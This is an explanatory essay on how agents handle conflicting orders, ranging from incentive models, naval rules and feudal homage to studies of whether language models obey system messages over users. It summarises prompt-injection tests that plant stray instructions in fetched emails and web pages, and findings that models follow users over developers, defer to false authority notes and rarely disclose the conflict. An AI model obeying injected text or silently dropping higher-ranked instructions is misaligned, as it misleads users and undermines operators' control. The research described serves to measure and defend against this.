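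### How competing bonuses cancel out

Avinash Dixit has studied why incentives tend to be weak in government, including in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997). One explanation is that public bodies answer to many principals with different aims, and the incentives they set partly offset each other. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes on the economics of uncertainty, derives this effect for two principals and two tasks.

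Suppose the brand manager can work on sales, which matter only to the marketing vice-president, or on savings, which matter only to the financial vice-president. Each unit of either result is worth *p* to the vice-president who cares about it. The size of the best bonus depends on three quantities:

- *α*, how much the brand manager dislikes risk
- *v*, the variance of the results, which measures how much they depend on luck
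- *k*, how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome

If the two vice-presidents set the bonuses together, the best bonus for each unit of result is

*p* / (1 + *αvk*)

This is less than the full value *p* because a bonus makes the brand manager's income depend on luck. Someone who dislikes risk will want a higher fixed salary to make up for it.

If the vice-presidents set their payments separately, each has to consider both kinds of result. The marketing vice-president offers a bonus for sales of

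*p* × (1 + *αvk*) / (1 + 2*αvk*)

and a negative bonus, or fine, for savings of

−*p* × *αvk* / (1 + 2*αvk*)

The financial vice-president does the reverse. The bonus and the fine for each result add up to

*p* / (1 + 2*αvk*)

With *n* principals, the 2 becomes *n*.

If each unit is worth $100 and *αvk* equals 1, the vice-presidents would together pay $50 for each unit of sales or savings. Acting separately, the marketing vice-president pays $66.67 for a unit of sales and deducts $33.33 for a unit of savings, while the financial vice-president pays $66.67 for savings and deducts $33.33 for sales. The brand manager therefore keeps $33.33 for a unit of either, a third less than if the vice-presidents had acted together, even though each offers a larger bonus.

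In this model, the marketing vice-president gains by fining the brand manager for saving the company money. The marketing vice-president gets nothing from the savings, and the brand manager finds the work of cutting costs tiring. The fine discourages that work, so the brand manager will accept a lower fixed salary for a less demanding job, and the marketing vice-president keeps the difference. The financial vice-president has the same reason to discourage work on sales.

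The brand manager's effort is proportional to the total bonus, so it also falls by a third. The loss to everyone combined is smaller, because less effort also means less fatigue and less risk. For a total bonus *s*, the combined gain from each task is

(*ps* − ½(1 + *αvk*)*s*²) / *k*

In this example, that is 2,500/*k* when the vice-presidents act together and about 2,222/*k*, or 11% less, when they act separately. With five principals and five tasks, the gain from each task would fall by 44%.

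The following figures show the total bonus for a result worth $100 to one of the principals:

| *αvk* | Principals act together | Two act separately | Five act separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.25 | $80 | $66.67 | $44.44 |
| 1 | $50 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 4 | $20 | $11.11 | $4.76 |

Competition between the principals does no damage when *αvk* is zero, for instance because the brand manager doesn't mind risk. This agrees with Bernheim and Whinston's result, since a united group would then have reached the ideal anyway. Otherwise, the damage grows with the number of principals and with how much luck affects the results.

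The example also assumes that working on sales doesn't make it harder to work on savings. In most jobs with two bosses it does, because both tasks take time from the same working hours. *Incentives for Effort* notes that the fines would be worse in that case.

One remedy is to stop each principal from basing payments on the other's results. If the marketing vice-president could reward only sales and the financial vice-president only savings, each would offer $50, the same as if they acted together. According to the lecture notes, keeping principals' information and payments separate is hard in practice, especially in politics.

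### What a model of payments leaves out

An offer of payment differs from an order. The brand manager can respond to both offers by doing some work on each task, but the nurse with the drip had no safe middle course. The model also assumes that the agent knows all the offers and works out the best response, so the agent never freezes, asks who is in charge or appeals to someone more senior.

Legitimacy has little place in the model either. In the equations, a dollar has the same effect whether or not the person offering it has any right to direct the agent. Bernheim and Whinston touch on the distinction when they exclude politicians who take bribes, because someone who bribes an official has to bargain, whereas a government has a constitutional power to tax and regulate. But this affects which cases they include, not how an agent responds to offers.

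Milgram's experimenters could not reward or punish anybody, so a model of payments explains almost nothing about why the volunteers stopped. The model is more useful for understanding the superintendents, because it suggests that two bosses who can each punish may weaken each other's influence even when both act sensibly.

### The latest order, once someone has reported the earlier one

An employer can also leave people with several superiors and write a rule for what to do when their orders conflict. The United States Navy Regulations of 1990 include such a rule for sailors and marines. If a petty officer tells a sailor to clean the deck and a lieutenant then tells her to load stores, she must immediately tell the lieutenant about the earlier order. If he insists on the new one, "it shall be obeyed", and she must report the change to the petty officer as soon as practicable.

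The version for officers adds that someone who receives a conflicting order must show the original order to the superior who gave the new one, unless instructed not to. The regulations also require an officer who overrides the orders of a common superior to report it to that superior immediately and show that the public interest required it. This requirement resembles the duty that Roughan places on authorities whose powers overlap.

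Reporting the first order probably settles many conflicts, because the lieutenant may not have known about it and may withdraw his own. If he insists, the sailor knows that he means to override it. She doesn't have to compare the two men's ranks or decide which job matters more. The last superior to give an order is also likely to have the most recent information.

The rule fails when there is no time to report, as was the case over Überlingen. Under the rule, the controller's repeated order to descend would also have overruled the advisory to climb, but international aviation rules now give the advisory priority.

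Under the Navy's rule, the two superiors can also keep reversing each other's orders. When the petty officer learns that the sailor is loading stores, he can order her back to the deck, and his becomes the latest order. The two superiors have to speak to each other for this to end. With Milgram's two experimenters, the latest order would have changed every few seconds.

In *RS Vwgh 1994/12/15 93/09/0005* (1994), Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, considered the case of a member of the armed forces accused of failing to report a conflict between orders, or of reporting it too late. The court treated the sequence of the orders as relevant, but gave more weight to when he should have noticed the conflict and whether he then had the time and opportunity to report it.

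The person who causes the conflict may also be at fault. *RS Vwgh 1997/6/26 95/09/0265* (1997), another military case, concerned someone whose intervention had left a subordinate with contradictory orders from two superiors. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that breaches of the duty of obedience in national defence are not, in principle, minor matters.

### A named superior

The Navy Regulations also use a rule much like Simon's. A commander who sets up a task force can put any eligible officer in charge of it, and everyone else in the force is subordinate to that officer. Nobody acquires the commander's powers just by being the senior officer present. When units from different armed services serve together, the highest-ranking eligible officer commands them all unless the President decides otherwise.

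Position often matters more than rank. A ship's commanding officer has authority over everyone attached to the ship, whatever their rank. A more senior officer who is aboard only as a passenger generally has no authority over the commanding officer, although the regulations make an exception for some admirals. The schoolchildren Laupa and Turiel studied also tended to give priority to an assigned position.

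If people know in advance which superior to obey, they don't need time to report a conflict when one arises. Under the regulations, if a ship's commanding officer is away or incapacitated, the executive officer, who is second in command, takes over.

How well the rule works also depends on the judgement of the person it names. The regulations let a subordinate relieve a commanding officer only in extraordinary circumstances. The subordinate must be next in line for command, unable to consult a common superior and certain that the commander isn't following instructions the subordinate doesn't know about. The need for relief must also be "obvious and clear". These conditions protect commanders from ambitious deputies, but they make the exception useless for an ordinary mistake, such as a surgeon misjudging the risk of a clot.

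### Separate domains

The Navy Regulations divide authority on a hospital ship by subject. The ship's commanding officer normally limits his control of the hospital to military matters such as discipline, security and fire protection. The hospital has its own commanding officer, who controls its staff, money and medical methods. A sailor who works in the hospital can therefore take orders from both without conflict, as long as each keeps to his subjects.

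This lets both kinds of expert give the sailor orders, which strict single command would prevent. *Incentives for Effort* suggests the same remedy for competing bonuses.

However, domains overlap. The ship's commander is responsible for keeping the ship watertight, and the hospital's commander for treating patients. If the ship is taking on water, the ship's commander may order a watertight door shut while the hospital's commander needs it open to move a patient to the operating theatre. Each is acting within his own domain. Under the regulations, the ship's commander decides such conflicts, because the hospital's commander is subordinate to him.

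Dividing authority also means that subordinates may have to judge where each superior's authority ends. Under the Austrian army's general regulations, soldiers should not follow orders from a person or body without authority over the matter (JUSLINE, *§ 7 ADV Gehorsam*). This protects them from officers who interfere in other people's business, but a soldier who wrongly rejects an order as outside an officer's authority disobeys a valid order.

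### Ranking lords in advance

Medieval vassals had a similar problem with higher stakes. A vassal promised a lord loyalty and service, often in return for an estate called a fief. Many held fiefs from several lords, who might go to war with each other. End of Europe's Middle Ages' *Order of Loyalties* explains that it was therefore often necessary to set out which lord came first. In a grant of 1200, for example, Jocelyn d'Avalon became the sworn man of the count of Troyes in return for a manor, but kept an existing allegiance to someone else.

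The Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *John of Toul's Homage to the Count of Champagne* records a more elaborate promise from the 13th century. John declared himself the liege man, or sworn vassal, of Countess Beatrice of Troyes and her son, the count of Champagne, "against every creature, living or dead". But he made exceptions for three other lords: Enjorand of Coucy, John of Arcis and the count of Grandpré.

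He also said what he would do if the count of Grandpré went to war with Champagne. If the count was fighting in his own quarrel, John would fight for him in person and send Champagne the knights he owed for his fief there. If the count was only helping his friends, John would fight for Champagne in person and send one knight to Grandpré, but he would not enter the count's territory to make war on him.

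John's promise set the order of priority before a conflict arose, as do the rankings that developers now write for AI models. It also let him compromise by fighting for one side himself and sending knights to the other. Milgram's volunteers had no similar compromise to offer the experimenter they disobeyed.

The arrangement had weaknesses. Which side John had to join depended on whether the count of Grandpré was fighting his own war or someone else's, so each side would have had a reason to describe the quarrel in whichever way brought John to its aid. John also risked fighting knights he had himself sent to the other side.

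The lords of Champagne were themselves vassals. Another set of documents in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook includes a promise of liege homage to King Philip of France, also against all creatures, living or dead. In 1214 Countess Blanche asked the bishop of Langres to receive her son's homage as well. So even a vassal who had carefully ranked his lords could be drawn into a war that one of them had joined to serve another lord.

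John's promise put Coucy, Arcis and Grandpré ahead of Champagne but did not rank those three, so it gave him no way to choose if two of them went to war with each other.

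## Do language models follow the higher-ranked instruction?

Companies that develop AI models now rank the people and programs that may give those models instructions, just as John of Toul ranked his lords before they went to war with each other.

A language model generates text based on the text it has received so far. A company that builds a chatbot on such a model writes a system message, which comes before the user's messages and contains instructions for how the model should behave in every conversation. If the model can use tools, such as a web search or a program that opens files, their output is also added to the conversation.

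These sources can easily conflict without anyone meaning harm. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) give an example in which a model has to name data fields. The developer's policy specifies names like firstName, the user wants first-name, and a settings file opened by a tool calls for FIRST_NAME. One small model, Qwen3-8B, used the style in the settings file.

The software joins all these messages into one long text, with markers showing where each message begins and whether it came from the system, the user or a tool. This format doesn't force the model to favour one source. The model has to learn what the markers mean in training, so the only way to find out whether it follows a ranking is to test it.

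### The published rankings

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, quote the 2024 version, which gave the developer's message precedence over the user's when the two conflicted. By late 2025 the document had five levels:

1. root rules from OpenAI, which nobody else can override
2. system-level rules, which OpenAI can change but developers and users can't
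3. developers' instructions
4. users' instructions
5. guidelines, or defaults that developers and users can change

Researchers usually call the developer's instructions the "system message", and so does the rest of this section.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order isn't strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but can't make it work against their interests. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. The constitution therefore divides authority partly by subject, as the Navy Regulations do.

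Neither company gives a tool's output any authority beyond what someone with authority assigns it, and the same is true of the collision-avoidance system in a cockpit. For instance, a developer could tell a model to obey a program that checks permissions. These rankings settle only conflicts between levels, so conflicts within a level need a separate rule.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues introduced training for an instruction hierarchy by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on invented conflicts (described in Zeng, *Who is In Charge?*, 2025). Training methods have since improved. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 20 percentage points in conflicts from teaching models to reason about which instruction has priority.

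### Forty-one pairs of incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing in English and writing in Spanish, or using bullet points and using a numbered list (*How Language Models Choose Sides*). They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Each model answered 114,800 prompts, and a program checked which instruction each reply had followed.

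When given only one instruction, each model followed it at least 94% of the time. But when instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10%, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96%. These figures are averages over 25 combinations of wording, including some in which the user claimed that the system message no longer applied.

A high or low rate of following the higher-ranked instruction can mislead, because models tend to favor some responses regardless of rank. For example, a model that nearly always answers in English will seem to follow the system message when it asks for English and to ignore it when the user asks for English. Testing each conflict again with the instructions swapped corrects for this, since such a model will then follow the system message in about half of all conflicts. But a model may also tend to follow whichever instruction comes first,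 and swapping the instructions does not correct for that.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore also put both instructions in the user's message, where neither outranks the other. They calculated

effect of the system message = share following the system message's instruction − share following the same instruction when both come from the user

If a model follows the system message in 90% of conflicts but would have followed the same instructions 60% of the time anyway, the system message adds 30 percentage points. This comparison used only plain wording.

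| Model | Effect of the system message (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −29 |

Gemma 3 27B provides a check on the method because it has no separate system message. Its software pastes the developer's text into the user's message, so the effect should be close to zero, and it is. For half of these models, a clear difference in rank had no effect or seemed to make them less likely to follow the higher-ranked source, whereas Milgram thought that even a tiny lead in rank decides whom people follow.

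The negative figures probably make the Llama and Qwen models look worse than they are. Moving an instruction into the system message changes its rank, but it also puts the two instructions in separate messages. Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of separation alone in 14 models, including gpt-oss-20b. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The control therefore gives the first instruction an advantage that it loses in the real conflict, and a model could score below zero for that reason alone.

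In a cleaner comparison, Laddha and colleagues always sent the developer's instruction first, in its own message, but labelled that message as coming from the system in one version and from the user in the other. In formatting tasks, which are the closest to Balp-Straffon and colleagues' pairs, no model followed the instruction reliably less often when it had the system label. The two gpt-oss models followed it 11 to 14 points more often with that label.

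When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed the system version less often, by 6 to 49 points. The software also puts its tool descriptions in the system message, so the instruction may have lost influence because it appeared next to them.

### What happens to the losing instruction

A model that follows the user over the system might not have registered the system instruction, or it might have registered it and followed the user anyway. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked into this by examining the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that followed the system least. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict, before the model had written anything, which instruction it would follow. The probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the pair of instructions and their wording,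 so the model's activity contained predictive information beyond those facts.

Detecting which instruction won with a probe doesn't prove that the model still represents the losing one. Attempts to change the outcome are better evidence. On four of the pairs, Balp-Straffon and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity in the direction that their probes associated with following the system instruction. The share of coherent replies that followed it rose from 13% to 53%. Some of these successes were odd. In one, the system instruction called for the present tense, and the model avoided the past tense by writing about the future.

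Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, had more success by amplifying the influence of the system message's words inside the model and reducing the influence of the user's. Two Llama models and a Qwen model followed the system message in fewer than 18% of conflicts before this change and in 70% to 92% after it, without further training. The system's instruction must therefore already have been available to the models, but had too little influence on their replies.

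### Higher scores from commercial models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models, all of which anyone can download and most of which are small. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a study from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 24 models in July 2026, including several of the main commercial ones. Some ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 32 configurations.

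In 499 of the tests, the user asked for something that the system message ruled out. In one, the system message banned the word "example" and the user asked what "e.g." means. On average, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so in about 98% of cases, and one large Qwen 3 model did so in 60%.

A second set of tests put stray instructions into emails, web pages and other material that a tool had fetched, and checked whether the model stuck to the user's request. This is closer to an attack than to an ordinary disagreement. The average score on this set was 69.6%. GPT 5.4 scored highest overall, at 97.8%, with the two sets weighted equally. When Laddha and colleagues set a user's plain instruction against one in a settings file, one gpt-oss model followed the user's 77% of the time and the other 69%, counting only replies that followed one of the two instructions.

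Compliance varied widely with the kind of rule. Models stayed on a permitted topic 97% of the time but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53% of the time. Firmer wording also raised compliance, from 78% to 93% in a matched set of tests, when the system message included a stricter restatement of its rule and an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

These scores can't be compared directly with Balp-Straffon and colleagues' figures. McCauley and colleagues had no control in which both instructions came from the same source, so a model that would never insult a company's products anyway is scored as following the rule against it. Refusing the user's request also often counted as a pass. But the models didn't refuse everything, since they passed 96.6% of similar tests that contained no conflict.

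Some of the difference between models probably comes from training. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize system instructions, then the developer's, then the user's. In Laddha and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b followed a developer's instruction over a later conflicting one 76% of the time, while a Qwen 3.5 model of almost the same size did so only 35% to 37% of the time. The gap narrows to 51% against about 30% if replies that followed neither instruction count as failures. The two models also use different message formats, so training may not explain the whole gap.

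### Three places where compliance can fail

A score doesn't explain why a model followed the wrong instruction. In June 2026, Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divided the process into three stages. Suppose that the system message asks for replies only in English and the user asks for French. A model can go wrong in three ways:

- It overlooks the instruction about English (instruction identification).
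- It notices both instructions but decides that the user's counts (conflict resolution).
- It decides correctly on English and then replies in French (response realisation).

Kariyappa and Suh worked with three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. An automated evaluator read these steps for every failed reply and recorded the first stage that went wrong. The researchers also put up to eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request to test longer conversations.

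Longer conversations generally led to more failures. When nothing came between the two instructions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at the second stage, noticing both but choosing the wrong one. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed at the first stage and didn't mention the system's instruction. In separate security tests, failures at the last stage were most common in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These diagnoses are approximate because a model's written steps may not reflect everything that determines its reply.

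People fail at these stages too. About half of the nurses who accepted Hofling's telephone order failed at the first stage because they had not noticed the maximum dose on the label.

A longer conversation can make a model much less likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction. Gemma 4 31B followed a system message to use English over a later request for French 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two, but never when eight did. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly whether the messages conflicted, it almost always answered correctly.

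This same model gained the most from the system message in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study, and it followed 92% of the system's rules in McCauley and colleagues' tests. Both studies used short conversations. A good score on a short test is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave after an hour of use.

Since the model could recognise a conflict when asked, Kariyappa and Suh had it check for one every time. In one version, a second copy of the model looked for conflicts while the first was replying. In the other, the model reviewed its draft and corrected it. On Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better of the two versions removed at least 81% of the failures to follow formatting rules. Reviewing a draft takes extra time on every reply, including the great majority that involve no conflict.

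### Models seldom mention the conflict

Milgram's volunteers asked the two experimenters which of them was in charge, but language models usually follow one instruction without comment. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that acknowledge a conflict and found them in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two instructions. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study, six of the eight models commented on the conflict in 6% of replies or fewer. Gemma 3 27B commented in 34% of replies, but doing so didn't lead it to favour the system message.

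GPT-4o behaved more sensibly in Geng and colleagues' tests. Only 12% of its replies acknowledged the conflict, but those replies almost never went on to follow the user's instruction. When a reply doesn't acknowledge the conflict, the user can't tell whether the model is following a rule or making a mistake. For example, someone who asks for French and gets English may assume that the chatbot can't write French.

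### Job titles, expertise and majority opinion

Geng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks, combined with six pairs of incompatible rules about matters such as language, length and capital letters. The models followed the system's rule in only 10% to 46% of replies, averaged over several ways of presenting the conflict.

The final version of *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the claim that social cues influenced the models more than the difference between system and user did. The paper suggests that the models picked up these cues from human writing before any training on formal ranks, and that this earlier influence may be stronger.

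In these tests, the user gave two conflicting rules and attributed them to different sources, such as a chief executive and an intern, an expert source and a personal blog, or most professionals and only a few. Zeng and colleagues report how often three of the models followed the system message, or the source with the higher social standing, when the prompts were short.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Expert source over blog | Majority over minority |
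|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 42% | 48% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 43% | 55% | 52% |

Most of the social figures in the table are consistent with no social influence. A model unaffected by job titles would still follow the chief executive about half the time, or slightly less, because some replies satisfy neither rule. The table therefore doesn't establish that a chief executive has three to six times as much influence as a system message, although it appears to at first. With longer prompts, the two Llama models followed the favoured source in 51% to 61% of replies, which suggests a modest preference unless the favoured source usually came first.

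Models followed the system message much less often than chance would predict, which may be partly due to how the instructions were presented. The chief executive's and intern's instructions appeared in one message, while the system's and user's appeared in two. Laddha and colleagues found that splitting instructions across messages can by itself greatly reduce the influence of the first one. The comparison between the columns therefore mixes the effect of social standing with the effect of splitting the instructions.

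Zeng's follow-up in October 2025 gives better support for a social effect, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng measured how much each instruction's words contributed to the first word of the reply. The system message's words contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of conflicts. Words attributed to a majority contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%, well above the 50% expected from a model with no preference. The two kinds of conflict also looked quite different inside the model, so it doesn't seem to treat a system message the same way as an instruction from an important person.

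### Does this hold for current models?

Nobody seems to have tested social cues against formal rank in the leading models of late 2026. The models in the table date from 2024, and most of the contrast comes from the low figure for the system message. GPT-4o, from the same year, already followed the system in 47% of conflicts with short prompts. GPT 5.4 follows about 98% of system rules in McCauley and colleagues' tests. Those tests didn't include users who invoked a chief executive, but such a user would have to change the model's behaviour a great deal to outweigh its response to rank.

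Newer studies of social standing alone have had mixed results, and they tested how models answer questions rather than which instructions they follow. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a partner's credentials made little difference to how models treated the partner's views. Telling a model that its partner was a senior expert whose judgement deserved weight had a much larger effect, but that is itself an instruction. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) similarly reports that calling one model the "instructor" did not make it dominate a group of three solving a logic puzzle.

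Claims of expertise seem to have more influence on matters of fact. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that three small models deferred to authority figures over the facts when answering medical questions. Laddha and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" backed a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of eight models, including gpt-oss-20b, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. However, a model that is easily misled by an expert about what to believe could still ignore a chief executive's instruction about what to do.

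A fair test would vary rank and social standing separately. Researchers could attribute the system message's instruction to the chief executive in some conversations, the user's instruction in others, and neither in the rest, keeping the two instructions in separate messages throughout. If attributing an instruction to the chief executive changed compliance by 5 points and putting it in the system message changed compliance by 40, rank would matter more.

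## What should a machine do when two instructors have equal standing?

A ranking that puts developers above users doesn't help an AI model choose between two users. Suppose Ruth, who manages sales, and Martin, who manages the factory, have equal rank and share an assistant that can send email for them. At ten in the morning, Ruth tells the assistant to send a contract to a customer that day. The assistant is still filling in the details at two, when Martin tells it to hold the contract. The customer will buy elsewhere if nothing arrives by midnight, and neither manager has seen the other's message.

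Once the contract goes out, the company can't take it back. The assistant can hold it for a few hours without doing any harm, but holding it past midnight is just as final as sending it.

### What the developers tell their models

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow every applicable instruction except one that conflicts with a higher authority or with "a later instruction at the same authority". Both managers are users, so the model should follow Martin, who wrote second. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, with later commands still replacing earlier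 ones at the same level.

This rule makes sense for a single user. Someone who asks for bullet points and later for a numbered list has changed their mind. But Martin's message doesn't show that Ruth has changed hers, and he might not have sent it if he had known about the deadline. The message format that OpenAI described in 2025 labels both messages as a user's and has no field for which user wrote each one. A company can add names to the text, but Ruth's and Martin's messages still rank as if they came from one user who wanted the contract sent and then wanted it held.

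An instruction's authority also depends on how it reaches the machine. Martin's order counts if he types it into the shared conversation, but if Ruth pastes in an email from him, the 2025 rules treat it as quoted text, which has no authority unless a higher instruction gives it some. The machine would then follow Ruth's order over Martin's objection, even though his objection came later and used the same words he would have typed.

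One example in the 2026 version is closer to the managers' problem. A user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask a simple question and then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, it shouldn't ask. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. With two managers, the difficulty is whom to ask. If Martin told the assistant in January never to send a contract without his approval, and Ruth now tells it to send one, letting Ruth confirm the exception would make Martin's safeguard useless.

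Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should lean towards the more cautious instruction when an operator's instructions conflict and one is more permissive than the other. Where there are several users, the operator can tell Claude how much authority each has and over what, so that one user might control a project's design and another its resources. This doesn't settle the dispute over the contract, because the company hasn't assigned such decisions to either manager.

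### Following the latest or the more cautious order

If the latest instruction wins, Ruth can check in at five, find the contract unsent and repeat her order, and the assistant will send it. Both managers would soon learn to write last, but this is harder for Martin. His instruction has to remain the latest until midnight, whereas Ruth's has to be the latest only for as long as it takes to send an email. The rule therefore favours whoever wants the irreversible action. The US Navy's version is better in this respect, because a sailor must report the first order before carrying out the second.

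Following the more cautious instruction removes this advantage but gives the other side a larger one. Martin could block any contract Ruth wanted to send, for any reason. The assistant would also need to know which instruction is more cautious. If the contract is for parts that keep a hospital's ventilators working, and the hospital's supply runs out tonight, sending it is the cautious choice. Anthropic's rule for operators mostly avoids this problem because it is based on how permissive the two instructions are, and a ban on swearing is plainly stricter than permission to swear.

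### Dividing the decision, asking and appealing

The company could tell the assistant that Ruth decides about customers and Martin about production. The assistant should then follow Ruth if Martin objects to the price, and Martin if the factory can't make the goods in time. But a contract commits both departments, and most serious disagreements about one will involve both. Each manager would also have a reason to present a problem as their own department's. For example, Martin might dislike the price but complain about the delivery date.

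With ten hours left until the midnight deadline, the obvious course is for the assistant to ask both managers. It would do better to write to them together, setting out both instructions and the deadline, because Martin may learn something that changes his mind. Asking each of them privately whether to send the contract would probably get the same two answers again.

Martin may also have a reason he can't share, such as a confidential report that the customer is close to bankruptcy. Clubic reports that the 2026 Model Spec forbids models from repeating private information in messages to other people. In its example, an email asking colleagues to change restaurant mentions dietary restrictions but leaves out the user's pregnancy. The assistant could tell Ruth that Martin wants to wait without telling her why, but she would then find it harder to judge whether he is right.

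The assistant can also ask too often. If it consults both managers every time they disagree about the font in a presentation, they will start to ignore its messages, including the one about the contract. It makes sense to ask when the action is hard to undo and there is time for an answer.

If Ruth and Martin can't agree, a director above both of them could decide. The director has a right to make the decision, and may also know about other customers or the company's cash position. But the director may be on a flight until morning or know less about this customer than either manager, and a two-person partnership has nobody higher to ask.

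### When doing nothing does harm

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models that they "should default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. This works at the root level because the rules there are mostly prohibitions, which a model rarely breaks by doing nothing. But users mostly ask for things to be done. If Ruth tells an assistant to act on the contract and Martin tells it not to, doing nothing obeys Martin and disobeys Ruth, whether or not the assistant meant to take his side.

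Some invented figures show how much this can cost. Let *p* be the chance that the contract contains a serious mistake. Sending a faulty contract would cost the company *L*, and losing a sound deal would cost it *M*. The expected losses are

- if the assistant sends it: *p* × *L*
- if the assistant holds it past midnight: (1 − *p*) × *M*

Doing nothing is better only when *p*, the chance of a mistake, is greater than *M* / (*L* + *M*), where *L* is the cost of a faulty contract and *M* is the cost of a lost deal. If a faulty contract would cost $50,000 and a lost deal $200,000, the chance of a mistake has to exceed 80%. If the faulty contract would cost $2 million instead, a 10% chance is enough.

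Now suppose that the assistant can ask, and that there is a 90% chance that the managers will settle the matter correctly before midnight. With a 30% chance of a mistake and the first set of costs, the expected losses are:

| What the assistant does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Sends the contract at once | $15,000 |
| Holds it and tells nobody | $140,000 |
| Asks, and holds it if nobody answers | $14,000 |
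| Asks, and sends it just before midnight if nobody answers | $1,500 |

Asking reduces the loss by 90%, whichever option the assistant favors. But the assistant still needs a fallback if nobody replies, and one fallback causes more than nine times as much loss as the other.

To choose the fallback this way, the assistant would have to estimate the chance of a mistake and the value of the deal, and so judge the question the managers are arguing about. Roughan's nurse had the same difficulty when she weighed clots against bleeding. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue this on their own initiative. By similar reasoning, an assistant shouldn't decide what is best for the managers' company and overrule one of them. It would be better for Ruth and Martin to choose the fallback themselves,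 before they know which of them it will favour.

The assistant may also be able to keep both options open. It could finish the contract, leave it ready to send and suggest that Ruth ask the customer for another day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company told agents to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible actions. According to thezvi, the 2026 version lowers this principle from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. If Ruth tells the assistant to send the contract without checking with anyone, it isn't clear whether that also removes the protection for Martin.

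### Why a fair-looking formula can reward exaggeration

The assistant could try to find out what each manager wants and do whatever is best for the two together, instead of picking one. In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a mathematical version of this problem. They started from the assistance game, in which a machine tries to bring about what a person wants but has to learn what that is from the person's behaviour. A single person gains nothing by misleading the machine, because the two have the same goal. But when the machine serves several people, it tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, so one of them may gain by misleading it about their own preferences.

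Suppose that sending the contract is worth $40,000 to Ruth's department and would cost Martin's $60,000. If both report these figures honestly, the total is −$20,000 and the assistant holds the contract. If Ruth instead claims $70,000, the total becomes $10,000 and the assistant sends it. Martin can then claim a loss of $100,000. If the assistant caps the figures, both managers will report the maximum, and the assistant won't be able to tell who cares more.

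Splitting the difference has the same weakness. Suppose Ruth wants delivery on day 4 and Martin wants it on day 8. The average is day 6, but if Ruth pretends to want day 0, the average becomes day 4, which is what she wants. If Martin expects this, he will ask for day 10 or later.

Always taking the later of the two dates would give Martin and Ruth no reason to lie about the date they want. Martin gets day 8 by asking for it, and Ruth can't bring the date forward by exaggerating her hurry. But the rule does this by letting whoever wants more time decide, much as the cautious rule gives Martin a veto over contracts.

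This is hard to avoid. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences among three or more possible outcomes, every rule that doesn't rely on chance either lets one person decide or leaves room for strategic behaviour. Economists can get round this with payments. The assistant could charge each department for the harm its report does to the other. Ruth would have to pay $60,000 to get the contract sent, but sending it is worth only $40,000 to her, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating. If both told the truth, however, Martin would get his way but owe $40,000, and few companies would run a shared assistant like this.

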